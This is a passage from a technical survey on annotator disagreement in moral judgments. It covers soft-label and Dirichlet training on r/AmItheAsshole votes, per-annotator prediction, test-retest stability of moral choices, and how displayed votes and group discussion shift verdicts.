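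A model can learn this distinction only if items have more than one vote. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, explain why with an example. A model gives each X-ray in a set a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. Either every scan is ambiguous, or half clearly call for a cast and half clearly don't, and the model can't tell them apart. With one doctor's opinion per scan, the labels split about evenly in both cases. With two independent opinions per scan, the doctors disagree on about half the scans if all are ambiguous, and on none if all are clear.

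Ahdritz and colleagues also prove when the division of entropy can be trusted. If the distribution a model predicts matches the actual spread of vote shares among all the items given that same prediction, then the expected entropy of that distribution equals the items' average controversy. A Dirichlet layer doesn't guarantee this match, so researchers have to check for it using items with several votes.

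If forum commenters copy one another, threads become more lopsided than they would under independent voting. A model trained with this loss can fit the extra lopsidedness only by lowering $A_i$, so some of what looks like model uncertainty may come from commenters influencing each other.

### The best score a model could reach

When annotators disagree, even a perfect model can't get a soft cross-entropy of zero. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), the report on a competition in learning from disagreement, notes that the lowest possible score depends on the entropy of the votes. A score of 0.7 might therefore be excellent on a contested dataset but poor on one where annotators mostly agree.

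Lourie and colleagues therefore estimated the score of an imaginary oracle that knows what share of the forum would give each verdict but not which members happened to vote. They call the estimate BEST, for Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus. They start from the prior mentioned in the previous section, a single Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\hat\alpha$ fitted to the votes on all the anecdotes. Adding one anecdote's votes to those parameters gives a distribution of plausible true shares for that anecdote, $\text{Dirichlet}(\hat\alpha + Y_i)$. They draw a set of shares from it, score them as if they were a model's prediction, and average the results over thousands of draws. For $n$ anecdotes, this estimates

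$$s = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{p_i \mid Y_i,\hat\alpha}\Big[\sum_j \frac{Y_{ij}}{N_i}\log p_{ij}\Big].$$

(The published formula omits the minus sign and the division by $n$.)

For an anecdote with five votes one way and three the other, a model that predicted exactly 62.5% would score 0.66, the entropy of those votes. With a uniform prior, the oracle's expected score is slightly worse, at 0.71, because the oracle predicts the forum's true share, which is probably not exactly 62.5%.

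In simulations of the Anecdotes data, BEST estimated the oracle's cross-entropy to within 0.1%, and the error was 1.1% with only three annotators per item. But the simulated voters were independent. If real commenters follow whoever posts first, a thread's votes are lopsided partly by chance, which no model could predict from the story, and BEST's estimate is too optimistic.

Lourie and colleagues published their model results in 2021, using BERT and RoBERTa, and they are now mainly of historical interest. These are the scores on the Anecdotes development set:

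| Training target | BERT, cross-entropy | RoBERTa, cross-entropy | RoBERTa, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1.081 | 1.043 | 0.278 |
| Soft label | 1.053 | 1.027 | 0.346 |
| Raw counts | 1.074 | 1.045 | 0.239 |
| Dirichlet-multinomial | 1.059 | 1.027 | 0.296 |
| BEST estimate | 0.735 | 0.735 | 0.682 |

Lower cross-entropy is better. F1 measures how well a model predicts the majority label, counting all five verdicts equally. It ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

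Soft labels and the Dirichlet loss both improved RoBERTa's cross-entropy by 0.016, about a twentieth of the gap to BEST. Soft labels also gave the best F1, so training on the full split of votes helped the model predict the majority label. The paper gives no error bars, and differences this small could be partly due to chance.

Training RoBERTa on raw vote counts worked slightly worse than training it on majority labels, which Lourie and colleagues attribute to the uneven weighting of threads. The Dirichlet loss also gives threads with more votes more weight, but that weight levels off as votes accumulate, because thousands of votes give hardly a better estimate of a thread's vote share than hundreds do. This may be why the Dirichlet loss avoided the problem.

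The paper's simple baselines all score 1.609, the same as a model that gives each of the five verdicts a 20% chance. A model that ignores the story and always predicts the forum's overall vote shares is harder to beat, and would score about 1.13 if every vote counts equally. By that rough standard, RoBERTa closed only about a quarter of the gap between that model and BEST. Lourie and colleagues suspected that RoBERTa struggled more with following complicated narratives than with basic moral judgment. It came much closer to BEST on the short Dilemmas, scoring 0.570 against 0.495. Current language models follow long stories far better, so these scores are weak evidence of how well they could do.

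### Predicting each annotator's verdict

A model can predict each annotator's judgment and then average the predictions, rather than predicting the split directly. This preserves information about who disagrees with whom, which can help explain why a vote is split. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022) introduced the approach for r/AmItheAsshole, treating each commenter as an annotator with their own pattern of judgment.

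*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a person's other comments help predict their verdicts, using 212,000 verdicts by 13,000 of the forum's commenters. The model was given a new story and comments that the same person had written elsewhere on the forum, and predicted whether that person would blame the story's author. It was right 67.0% of the time without any personal comments, 71.4% with the five comments most similar to the new story, and 65.9% with all of the person's comments.

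About 70% of the verdicts clear the author, so a model that always predicted "not at fault" would be nearly as accurate as the best version. But its F1 would be only about 41 out of 100, against 62.6 for the best version, so the best version had learned something about who blames whom. It was still far from being able to predict how the verdicts in a particular thread would divide.

Annotator-level methods did better in LeWiDi-2025, the third in a series of competitions called Learning With Disagreements. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its four datasets, which cover sarcasm in conversations, irony in social media posts, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another. None contains moral verdicts. Fifteen teams submitted predictions of each item's soft label, each annotator's own answer, or both.

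The organisers scored soft labels on irony and inference with the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between predicted and actual shares. A forecast of 70 to 30 for the wedding would score 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. For sarcasm and paraphrase, where annotators gave ratings on a scale, they used the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the ratings are. If everyone gave a 2, a prediction of 3 gets a lower score than a prediction of 6. For individual answers, they used the error rate on irony and inference, and the average distance from the true rating, as a fraction of the scale, on sarcasm and paraphrase. A perfect score is zero on every measure.

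Opt-ICL won both tasks, with an average rank of 1.5 across the four datasets in each. DeMeVa came second, with average ranks of 2.75 for soft labels and 2 for individual answers. This table compares Opt-ICL with the best rival on each dataset, and with a baseline that always gives the most common answer or distribution from the training data:

| Dataset | Soft labels: Opt-ICL | Best rival | Baseline | Individual answers: Opt-ICL | Best rival | Baseline |
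|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 0.422 | 0.428 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.300 | 0.316 |
| Sarcasm | 0.746 | 0.792 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.239 |
| Paraphrase | 1.200 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.119 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Inference | 0.449 | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.270 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

Opt-ICL won overall by doing consistently well. It led on soft-label scores for irony and sarcasm, but not by a statistically significant margin. The team twinhter scored best on paraphrase and inference, which had only 50 test items each, using a smaller model based on BERT. Opt-ICL still got 29% of individual answers about irony wrong, compared with 32% for the baseline.

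Sorensen and Choi (2025) built the winning system, described in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, by training a 12-billion-parameter language model on more than 40 datasets in which answers vary, then training it further on each competition dataset. To predict one annotator's answer, they filled the prompt with as many of that person's past answers as would fit, about 16 for irony and 29 for sarcasm. For the irony soft labels, they averaged the predicted probabilities over the people who had annotated the item.

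Annotators' past answers on similar cases helped the model much more than their age, gender and other background information. When Sorensen and Choi gave the model only one example per person, its soft-label score on sarcasm worsened from 0.746 to 0.851. Removing the background information changed it only to 0.751.

This method depends on knowing who the annotators are. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't measure how well systems predict annotators they haven't seen. On a forum, nobody knows in advance which members will comment on a thread, and many of those who do may have no earlier verdicts to learn from.

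In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave existing language models ten past answers from each annotator, but the models often predicted unanimity where people had split. This weakness would matter for contested moral cases. In one example, someone reminisces online about coins so old that a person could live on them for a day, and the reply is "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators called the reply ironic, although the exchange looks straightforward.

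A model that predicts about 0.5 for every item gets good distance scores on contested ones, according to *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026). Its Manhattan distance is only 0.2 for the wedding, but 0.94 for the man who read his sister's diary aloud, whom 97% blame. A test set therefore needs clear cases as well as contested ones, and the evaluation should also measure whether the model ranks the contested cases as more divided.

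### Fitting the votes perfectly

A model that matched the oracle on Anecdotes would have learned how members of one forum voted over six months, including how their votes split. For the wedding, it might output Dirichlet parameters of (600, 400), which put 95% of the probability on the first option getting between 57% and 63% of the vote. This output would predict with near certainty how similar readers would vote on first reading the story.

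That certainty has no bearing on reflective stability, because none of these losses includes a second verdict from anyone.

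## Separating wavering answers from settled differences between people

Two different populations could produce the wedding's vote of 60 to 40. In one, every reader is torn and has a 60% chance of blaming the man on any given day. In the other, readers have settled views, and 60% blame him every time they are asked while 40% never do. The soft label is (0.6, 0.4) in both cases, so a probe trained on it gets the same target.

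Asking the same readers again a week later would distinguish a population of settled readers from one of wavering readers. A settled reader always repeats the earlier answer. A wavering reader blames the man both times with probability 0.6 × 0.6 and clears him both times with probability 0.4 × 0.4, so the two answers agree only 52% of the time.

Two different readers disagree 48% of the time in both populations. Comparing that figure with how often people disagree with themselves gives the share of the disagreement that comes from wavering:

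$$w = \frac{P(\text{one person's two answers differ})}{P(\text{two people's answers differ})}.$$

The share $w$ is 100% in the wavering population and zero in the settled one. Most real groups probably lie in between. If 40 readers in 100 always blame the man, 20 never do and 40 toss a coin, the vote is still about 60 to 40. A reader asked twice then gives different answers 20% of the time, on average, and $w$ is 0.20/0.48, or 42%.

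In the wavering population, everyone leans slightly towards blame. The majority label therefore matches each reader's leaning, whereas in the settled population it is wrong for 40% of readers.

### Causes of disagreement

Wavering answers and settled differences between people can each have several causes. Xu and Jurgens sort the causes by whether they lie in the text, the task or the annotator. They also describe four categories that Sandri and colleagues proposed in 2023: sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity.

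Annotators could disagree about the wedding for four reasons. An annotator in a hurry might misread who stayed away from what. Annotators who don't know why the sister left the partner out may guess differently, for example that the venue was small or that she held a grudge. Some may take "in the wrong" to mean that the man did something bad, and others that he behaved worse than his sister did. Annotators who agree on all of this can still disagree about whether loyalty to a partner outweighs loyalty to a sister.

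Sandri and colleagues found that subjectivity was the main cause of disagreement about offensive language. According to Xu and Jurgens, fine-grained rating scales produce more disagreement than yes-or-no labels, and fatigue shifts people's answers as they work.

Carelessness should mostly cause wavering, and differences in values should mostly cause settled differences, but there are exceptions. A reader who fills in missing information the same way every time, for example by assuming a grudge, will give the same verdict every time, which can look exactly like a difference in values. A reader who cares equally about both loyalties may waver even when the story is clear and they are paying full attention.

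Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, tested whether repeat answers could reveal the cause of a disagreement. They proposed that when people disagree about an item, it is subjective if they repeat their own earlier answers, and ambiguous or difficult if they contradict them. Sixteen annotators labelled 50 items from each of four language tasks, including offensive-language detection, and labelled them again two weeks later. The team had picked items that divided earlier annotators. Two annotators agreed 66.7% of the time on average, and an annotator's first and second answers matched 74.2% of the time.

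By the formula above, about three-quarters of this disagreement came from wavering (25.8/33.3). For offensive language, the closest of the four tasks to moral judgment, the share was about four-fifths. These figures are rough because there were only 16 annotators, but they suggest that a close vote can reflect much less settled disagreement than it seems to.

The proposed method for diagnosing causes did not work. Two researchers labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their labels were not significantly related to how often people agreed with one another or with themselves. The researchers also hardly agreed with each other on the labels, so the fault could lie in the labels as much as in the method. Even with perfect labels, the causes would be hard to tell apart, because readers can waver when their values conflict and can consistently misunderstand an item.

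Repeat answers from the same annotator are scarce. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how consistent individual annotators were.

### Repeated choices between kidney patients

Much of the best evidence on repeated moral choices concerns kidney transplants. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 choices, and participants took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, six of the choices came up twice in every session. The team shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to make repeats harder to recognise. The results cover the 52 of 82 recruits who gave at least 300 answers.

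The team designed three of the repeated choices to be easy and three to be hard. In the hardest, labelled S2C2, one patient would gain 10 years of life, has an elderly dependant, has waited five years, could work 20 hours a week afterwards and is underweight. The other would gain 20 years, has no dependants, has waited three years, could work 40 hours and is obese. The first patient was chosen 52.9% of the time.

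A participant's stability on a choice is the fraction of their answers that match their more frequent answer. It ranges from 50% to 100%.

| Choice | Majority share | Mean stability | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2U1 (easy) | 99.2% | 99.0% | 3.8% |
| S2U2 (easy) | 99.7% | 99.6% | 1.7% |
| S2U3 (easy) | 99.5% | 99.4% | 1.9% |
| S2C1 (hard) | 63.2% | 85.8% | 14.1% |
| S2C2 (hard) | 52.9% | 86.4% | 14.4% |
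| S2C3 (hard) | 71.9% | 87.9% | 14.5% |

These figures are enough to estimate how much of the disagreement came from wavering. Let $p_i$ be the probability that person $i$ picks the first patient on any one occasion, and let $m$ be the average of $p_i$ over everyone. If an answer counts as 1 for the first patient and 0 for the second, the variance of all the answers splits into two parts:

$$m(1-m) = \mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)] + \text{Var}(p_i).$$

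The total variance in answers is the average variance within people, which measures wavering, plus the variance between people, which measures settled differences. For S2C2, the total is 0.529 × 0.471 = 0.249.

A person's stability $s_i$ is either $p_i$ or $1-p_i$, whichever is larger, so $p_i(1-p_i) = s_i(1-s_i)$. The average of this quantity depends only on the mean and standard deviation of stability:

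$$\mathbb{E}[s_i(1-s_i)] = 0.864 \times 0.136 - 0.144^2 = 0.097.$$

Wavering within people therefore accounts for 0.097/0.249, or 39%, of the variance, and settled differences between people account for the other 61%. The same calculation gives a wavering share of 44% for S2C1 and 42% for S2C3, two other hard choices.

This split of the variance is the same quantity as $w$. On S2C2, two answers from the same person would differ about 19% of the time, and answers from two different people about 50%.

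The calculation assumes that everyone gave about the same number of answers, that each person had a fixed probability of choosing the first patient, and that each answer was independent of the person's other answers. Someone who chose the first patient for five sessions, then changed their mind and chose the second for the next five, would have a stability of 50%, the same as someone who was equally likely to choose either patient each time. The within-person part therefore includes lasting changes of mind as well as wavering. If people remembered and repeated their earlier answers, the calculation understates wavering.

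Participants gave about 18 answers to each repeated choice, and a sample this small makes people look slightly more consistent than they are. Correcting for this raises the within-person part for S2C2 from 39% to about 41%. The small number of participants is a more serious problem, because mean stability could be off by four percentage points in either direction. That error alone would allow a within-person part anywhere from about a quarter to a half.

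Very different groups could also produce the same two-fifths average. It would result if nearly two-fifths of people chose by coin toss and the rest never changed their answers, or if everyone departed from their usual answer about one time in nine. The participants fell somewhere between these cases. On the hard choices, individual stability ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six repeated choices.

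Careless clicking explains little of the wavering. After each choice in this study, participants saw a window where they could confirm it or go back, and on the repeated choices they went back less than 2% of the time. On S2C2, participants took an average of 13.7 seconds to give answers that differed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds to give the rest.

Close calls explain more of the wavering. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, such as years of life gained, and then calculated a priority score for every patient. On the hard choices, people wavered more when their scores for the two patients were closer together, with a rank correlation of 0.54 between the size of the gap and the stability of their answers. Many of the people who wavered had apparently considered the choice and found little to separate the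 patients.

### Why near-unanimous verdicts look stable

People were much more consistent on the easy choices than on the hard ones. Most of this difference follows from arithmetic, so it is weak evidence that people hold uncontroversial verdicts more firmly.

Neither part of the variance can be negative, so the average variance within people can't exceed the total, $m(1-m)$. If the overall vote is the same on both occasions, one person's two answers must therefore agree at least $1 - 2m(1-m)$ of the time on average. This minimum is 94% for the man who read his sister's diary aloud, whom 97% of annotators blame. It is 68% for an 80-to-20 split and 52% for the wedding.

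The minimum for Boerstler and colleagues' measure of stability is even simpler to find, because it equals the majority share. If 99.2% of all answers favour one patient, on average at least 99.2% of a person's answers match that person's usual choice. Mean stability on the three easy choices was about as low as it could have been. (It was 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points below the minimum, probably because some people gave more answers than others.) On the hard choices the minimum ranged from 53% to 72%, so the observed 86% to 88% is a real finding about the participants.

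A correlation between consensus and repeat stability is therefore no evidence that consensus survives reflection.

High stability on a contested item is more informative because it shows that different people make up the two sides, though not that either side has thought about the other's reasons.

### Noise, learning and changes of mind

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version of the kidney study to find out why people change their answers. They analysed responses from 404 people who had completed three to five sessions. The patients now had eight features, and the six repeated choices ranged from an easy one, where seven features favoured the same patient, to hard ones, where the features split four to four. On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and more often when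 the choice was harder.

The team also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person tended to agree less when more time separated the sessions, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Keswani and colleagues then divided participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their repeated answers and the stability of their fitted models:

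| Repeated answers | Fitted model | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer features over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Also relied on fewer features, but started with more |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept weighing many features in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Changed the weights of many features considerably |

Dividing people at the median labels about half of them unstable on each measure, however steady they are, so the group sizes don't show how common instability is. A person who starts by weighing eight features and ends by weighing three may have worked out what matters, or may be tired from reading about kidney patients. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't show which explanation is right. They argue that an AI system should follow a change that reflects better-formed values and ignore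 one caused by fatigue, which would require asking people for their reasons.

Neural networks trained to predict each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For the unstable group, the error rate generally rose with time since training. Old answers therefore become less reliable for predicting some people's choices than others', whatever the cause of the change.

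Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tested more directly whether people have reasons for changing their answers. Participants read six dilemmas in which killing one person would save others, and rated whether the agent should do it from 1 (definitely) to 7 (definitely not). They answered in three waves, six to eight days apart, with 288 participants in the first two waves and 241 in the third. The characters' names changed between the first two waves to make the dilemmas harder to recognise.

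Between the first two waves, an average of 14% of participants crossed from one side of the scale to the other. The figure was lowest (8%) for a surgeon who could kill a patient to give the organs to five others, and highest (20%) for someone who could divert poison gas from a room with five workers to a room with one. The average reversal covered 3.6 points of the scale, which is more than a small adjustment around the midpoint. Another 11% of participants moved onto the midpoint or away from it.

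The correlation between a participant's ratings in the first two waves averaged 0.66. If each rating combines a settled view with independent wavering, about a third of the variance was within people, close to the two-fifths in the kidney study.

The odds of a reversal between the second and third waves were about five times higher for participants who had reversed their verdict between the first two than for those who had not. If people had changed their minds for good reasons, their new verdicts should have lasted, so the overall pattern looks like wavering, though a few of the changes could have been lasting. Scores on tests of reflectiveness and open-mindedness also did little to predict who would change.

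Participants' own reports support the same conclusion. Nearly half said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them outside the study, and 16% said they had changed their minds as a result. These participants made 19% of the reversals between the first two waves, only slightly more than their share of the sample. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that people are often poor judges of why they changed their minds. The study also did not deliberately prompt reflection, unlike experiments that give people arguments or other people's opinions.

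These dilemmas are artificial, but that may not be why the answers were unstable. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) compared such dilemmas with two moral questionnaires and found judgments to be similarly stable on all three. None of these studies used everyday stories like those in Scruples, where readers must interpret a long, one-sided account. Wavering could well be more common with such stories.

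### Removing the wavering from a vote

A few repeat answers can be used to correct many answers given only once. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for estimating how people would vote if everyone gave their primary label, the one they would choose most often if they judged the same item many times with no memory of earlier answers.

Suppose that each annotator departs from their primary label with probability $f$. One person's two answers differ when exactly one of them is a departure, which happens with probability $r = 2f(1-f)$. Researchers can measure $r$ from repeat answers and solve for $f$. If $p$ is the observed share of one of two labels, the share of people whose primary label it is comes to

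$$f = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}, \qquad p^* = \frac{p-f}{1-2f}.$$

In the settled version of the wedding, $r$ is zero and $p^*$ stays at 60%. In the wavering version, $r$ is 0.48, $f$ is 0.4 and $p^*$ is 100%, because everyone blames the man more often than not.

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to 1.8 million online comments that annotators had labelled as toxic or not. The data included about 100,000 repeat labels. These were too few to estimate $f$ for each comment, so the team grouped comments by how divided the votes were and estimated one value per group. For comments with a majority of between 55% and 60%, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives an $f$ of about 0.18. A vote of 60 to 40 then becomes about 65 to 35. (The paper's own figures for this example are 54% toxic, 28% non-toxic and 18% non-primary labels, which give nearly the same split once the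 last group is left out.)

Most of the disagreement remained after the correction. The team measured its effect on classifiers with ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one. The best published models scored 0.95 on majority labels. An ideal classifier that always predicted the majority label would score 0.70 on the raw votes and 0.73 on the estimated primary labels, so wavering accounted for only 0.03 of its 0.30 shortfall from a perfect score.

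To check the method, the team used 2,662 cases where an annotator had labelled the same comment at least three times, and treated that person's most frequent answer as the primary label. When applied to one answer per person, the correction closed 27% of the accuracy gap between the single answers and the primary labels.

The method's main weakness for moral verdicts is that it assigns everyone the same $f$ within a group of items. In the earlier example, 40 readers always blame the man, 20 never do and 40 toss a coin. The method estimates that 63% have "in the wrong" as their primary label and 37% have the opposite, even though 40 of the readers have no primary label. The kidney study found differences of this kind between people. Gordon and colleagues concede that an annotator who wavers might accept either answer.

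Many datasets contain no repeat answers. For these, the team estimated $f$ from how well an algorithm could predict each annotator's labels from those of similar annotators, because a perfect predictor of primary labels would be wrong only when the annotator departed from them. On one set of adult-content ratings, this gave an average $f$ of 0.23, compared with 0.05 from repeat answers. This estimate still requires knowing which labels came from the same person. Scruples keeps only the vote counts, so applying the method to it would require a value of $f$ from another source.

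### Learning each annotator's habits

Models of individual annotators can also help distinguish wavering from settled differences. If annotators only wavered around a shared view, knowing who had labelled an item would not help predict its label. *Learning Moral Diversity* tested this on labels from its 23 annotators for 35,108 tweets. For each of five moral foundations, such as care or loyalty, an annotator could mark a tweet as expressing the virtue, the corresponding vice, or neither.

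The study compared three versions of a model built on BERT. The basic version made the same prediction for every annotator. The second added three numbers per annotator, one for each possible label, to raise or lower that label's score on every tweet. The third, most flexible version gave each annotator a separate set of weights, so two people could respond differently to the same features of a text. On tweets held back from training, the average F1 for individual labels was 62.6 for the basic version, 66.8 with the three added numbers and 72.8 with separate weights.

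So at least some of the disagreement was systematic. Separate weights helped most on purity (56.3 to 72.9) and authority (57.3 to 71.3), where annotators agreed relatively little. The gain for fairness was only about five points.

Systematic differences between annotators need not be differences in moral values. One annotator may need a stronger hint of morality than another before marking a tweet at all. About two-fifths of the total gain came from the three added numbers, which measure only how readily each annotator uses each label, and simple counts of how often each person had used each label worked about as well in their place. The labels also concern what a tweet expresses, so two people can agree that a tweet appeals to loyalty but disagree about whether the appeal is right.

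The version with separate weights predicted individual annotators better, but it was substantially worse than the basic version at predicting the majority label. For this comparison, the researchers trained the basic version on majority labels. For the version with separate weights, they averaged the predictions for all 23 annotators and took the most likely label. They attribute the worse result to gaps in the data. Each annotator had labelled only some of the tweets, and some groups of annotators had no tweets in common, so the model had to predict how people would label tweets unlike any they had seen.

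Some of the remaining errors in predicting individual labels come from annotators wavering, and others come from settled habits that the model failed to learn. Separating the two would require some of the same annotators to label the same tweets again.

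## What discussion and others' opinions do to contested moral judgments

People often answer a repeated question differently even when nothing has happened in between. To find out what changes a moral judgment, researchers ask for it twice and, in between, show people others' verdicts or an argument, have them discuss the question, or give them time to think. If the first round of votes predicted which judgments changed, existing vote counts could help estimate the judgments people would make after reflection.

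### Showing people how others voted

Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, showed people only a summary of the vote. They took 135 stories from r/AmItheAsshole, each with at least 50 verdicts, and deliberately included many close votes. In 105 stories, the smaller side had 30% to 50% of the verdicts. They merged the forum's labels into two verdicts, counting the label that blames everybody as blaming the story's author and the label that blames nobody as clearing the author.

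Each of 2,159 participants read two stories. For each story, they gave a verdict and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. They then saw a screen and gave both answers again. One group's screen showed the percentage of forum voters who agreed and disagreed with them. A second group's showed how many commenters on each side sounded certain, as judged by a language model from the comments' wording. A third group saw both, and a control group chose a topic label for the story instead.

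The team counted a judgment as weakened if the verdict changed or confidence fell, and as strengthened if the verdict stayed the same and confidence rose. The strengthening rates exclude people who started at full confidence, because their confidence couldn't rise.

| Information shown | Weakened | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Certainty on each side | 10.6% | 25.6% |
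| Split of the vote | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

Showing participants the split tripled both rates. The direction in which a judgment changed depended largely on whether the participant was in the majority or the minority. Of the judgments that turned out to be in the minority, 27.3% weakened, compared with 7.9% of those in the majority.

In the team's statistical model, the odds of weakening grow in proportion to $e^{4.52d}$, where $d$ is the share of the forum that disagrees with the participant, not how evenly the forum is divided. In the wedding story, someone who clears the man would learn that 60% disagree, and someone who blames him would learn that 40% do. The model gives the first person about 2.5 times the odds of weakening. For the diary story, where the vote was 97 to 3, the ratio would be about 70, although few of the 135 stories were that one-sided. The people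 most likely to weaken are therefore the few dissenters on an uncontroversial story.

Other people's certainty also affected participants' judgments. Among participants who saw only the certainty figures, 18.5% of judgments weakened when the participant's own side appeared less certain than the other, compared with 5.3% when it appeared at least as certain. When participants also saw the split, their opponents' certainty no longer made a clear difference, but certainty on their own side still made their judgments less likely to weaken. The seriousness of the harm in a story was not consistently related to whether judgments weakened or strengthened.

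Giving way to a displayed vote is social influence rather than reflection. The participants learned no new facts about the story and met no argument they had overlooked. A vote can be relevant information, because someone who finds that most readers disagree with her has some reason to suspect that she missed something. But she can't learn from the vote what she missed, and the direction in which it influences her depends on how the majority voted. *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (Keshmirian, 2021) describes an experiment by Kundu and Cummins in which people's judgments moved towards the majority opinion, whether the majority permitted an act or condemned it. By contrast, the content of an argument about what a brother owes his sister doesn't depend on how the forum voted. If giving way to a vote counted as reflection, votes would predict reflected judgments for the uninteresting reason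 that they had caused them.

Participants' own explanations fit this account. Of those who saw only the split and gave a usable explanation, 32% mentioned the split. One wrote that an almost even vote left them "a little uncertain either way". Another, who did not change their answer, wrote, "I'm not swayed by other people's opinions."

Chen and colleagues estimated the effect of disagreement only for people who had seen the vote. A better test of whether controversy itself predicts change would be whether the control group, who never saw the vote, wavered more on the contested stories. Only about 57 judgments weakened in that group, so the estimate would be rough. Participants also gave their second answers immediately after their first, and nobody asked them again later.

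### Discussion in groups of three

Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, let live audiences in two countries exchange reasons about controversial acts, with 3,288 participants in the first study and 582 in the second. Participants heard four scenarios, such as ending a pregnancy after 20 weeks. They rated how acceptable each act was from 0 to 10 and how confident they were on a similar scale. They then discussed each scenario in groups of three for up to two minutes. Each group wrote down a shared rating if all three could accept one, and an X otherwise. Finally, each person rated the acts again.

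Members of many groups started far apart, since between 34% and 56% of participants, depending on the scenario, had chosen 0 or 10. The range of a group's ratings (highest minus lowest) strongly predicted whether it would agree, and groups with wider ranges were less likely to do so.

Groups with symmetric starting ratings, such as 0, 5 and 10, agreed more often than groups with the same range but lopsided ratings, such as 0, 9 and 10. The effect was small in the larger study and imprecise in the smaller one. If groups settle disputes through a mediator, the symmetric group should agree more easily, because the member at 5 can talk to both sides. If they settle disputes by majority, the lopsided group should agree more easily, because two members already think alike and can press the third.

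Agreement was also more likely when the members at the extremes were unsure and the member in the middle was confident. Navajas and colleagues call people who are confident in a middle rating "confident grays". They are fairly common, as 29.4% of those who rated an act 5 put their confidence at 8 or higher. The middle member had the most influence on the shared rating, and influence increased with confidence.

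Two minutes of talk that must end in a single number allows little reflection, and a group whose members start at 0, 5 and 10 might write down 5 just to finish. The individual ratings afterwards are better evidence. In groups that had agreed, the first rating of the member at one extreme helped predict the final rating of the member at the other extreme, with a weight of 0.33. In groups that had not agreed, the weight was 0.01. It was also practically zero among 98 people who rated the acts twice without discussion and whom the team later sorted into imaginary groups. People in the groups that agreed had therefore moved towards their opponents in their own ratings too. Discussion may not explain all of this movement, because open-minded people are probably more likely both to reach agreement and to change their ratings.

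Discussion made groups more extreme about as often as it made them more moderate. In 41.1% of discussions the group's average individual rating moved away from the middle of the scale, in 42.5% it moved closer, and in 16.4% it stayed the same distance away. Moves towards the middle were larger on average (1.49 points) than moves away from it (1.11 points).

The starting ratings partly predicted which would happen. Symmetric groups and groups that reached agreement were more likely to become moderate, but lopsided groups that agreed were less likely to. For example, the group at 0, 9 and 10 has an average of 6.3, so if everyone settles near the middle member's 9, agreement makes the group more extreme.

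These are signs that first opinions contain information about what discussion will do. But they come from graded ratings and confidence scores, which a count of yes-or-no verdicts doesn't include, and from people who then talked in groups of three, which the forum's voters didn't do. Participants also gave their final ratings right after the discussions, so those ratings can't show how many of the changes lasted.

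### Alone again after the group

People may accept a verdict in a group that they would not give alone. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, tested this by having people judge the same cases privately, then as a group, then privately again. In each case, someone breaks a moral rule to benefit a larger number of people. In one, a journalist ignores evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder, because publishing it would wreck a trade deal that will create 10,000 jobs.

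In the first experiment, 73 people in 16 groups rated 16 such choices from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (totally acceptable). Each group discussed half of the cases for up to three minutes each and agreed on a rating. The groups rated the choices as more acceptable than their members did in private. When the members rated the cases alone again, their average ratings were no different from before, even for the cases they had discussed.

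The second experiment took place online, with 70 people and eight cases. The average rating was 3.87 in private, 4.11 in groups and 4.01 in private afterwards. The last average doesn't differ significantly from either of the others, though at face value more than half of the shift seen in groups remained. It is therefore uncertain whether people returned to their earlier private opinions, as they clearly did in the first experiment.

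Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that being in a group makes people less anxious, and so more willing to approve of breaking a rule. Anxiety did fall after the group stage of the second experiment. But it fell further in the final private stage, when ratings were no more accepting than in the groups, so lower anxiety is at best part of the explanation. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* supports a different explanation. It uses a statistical model to separate how much people care about consequences, how much they care about moral norms, and how reluctant they are to act at all. Groups gave more weight to consequences than individuals did, but they cared just as much about norms and were just as reluctant to act.

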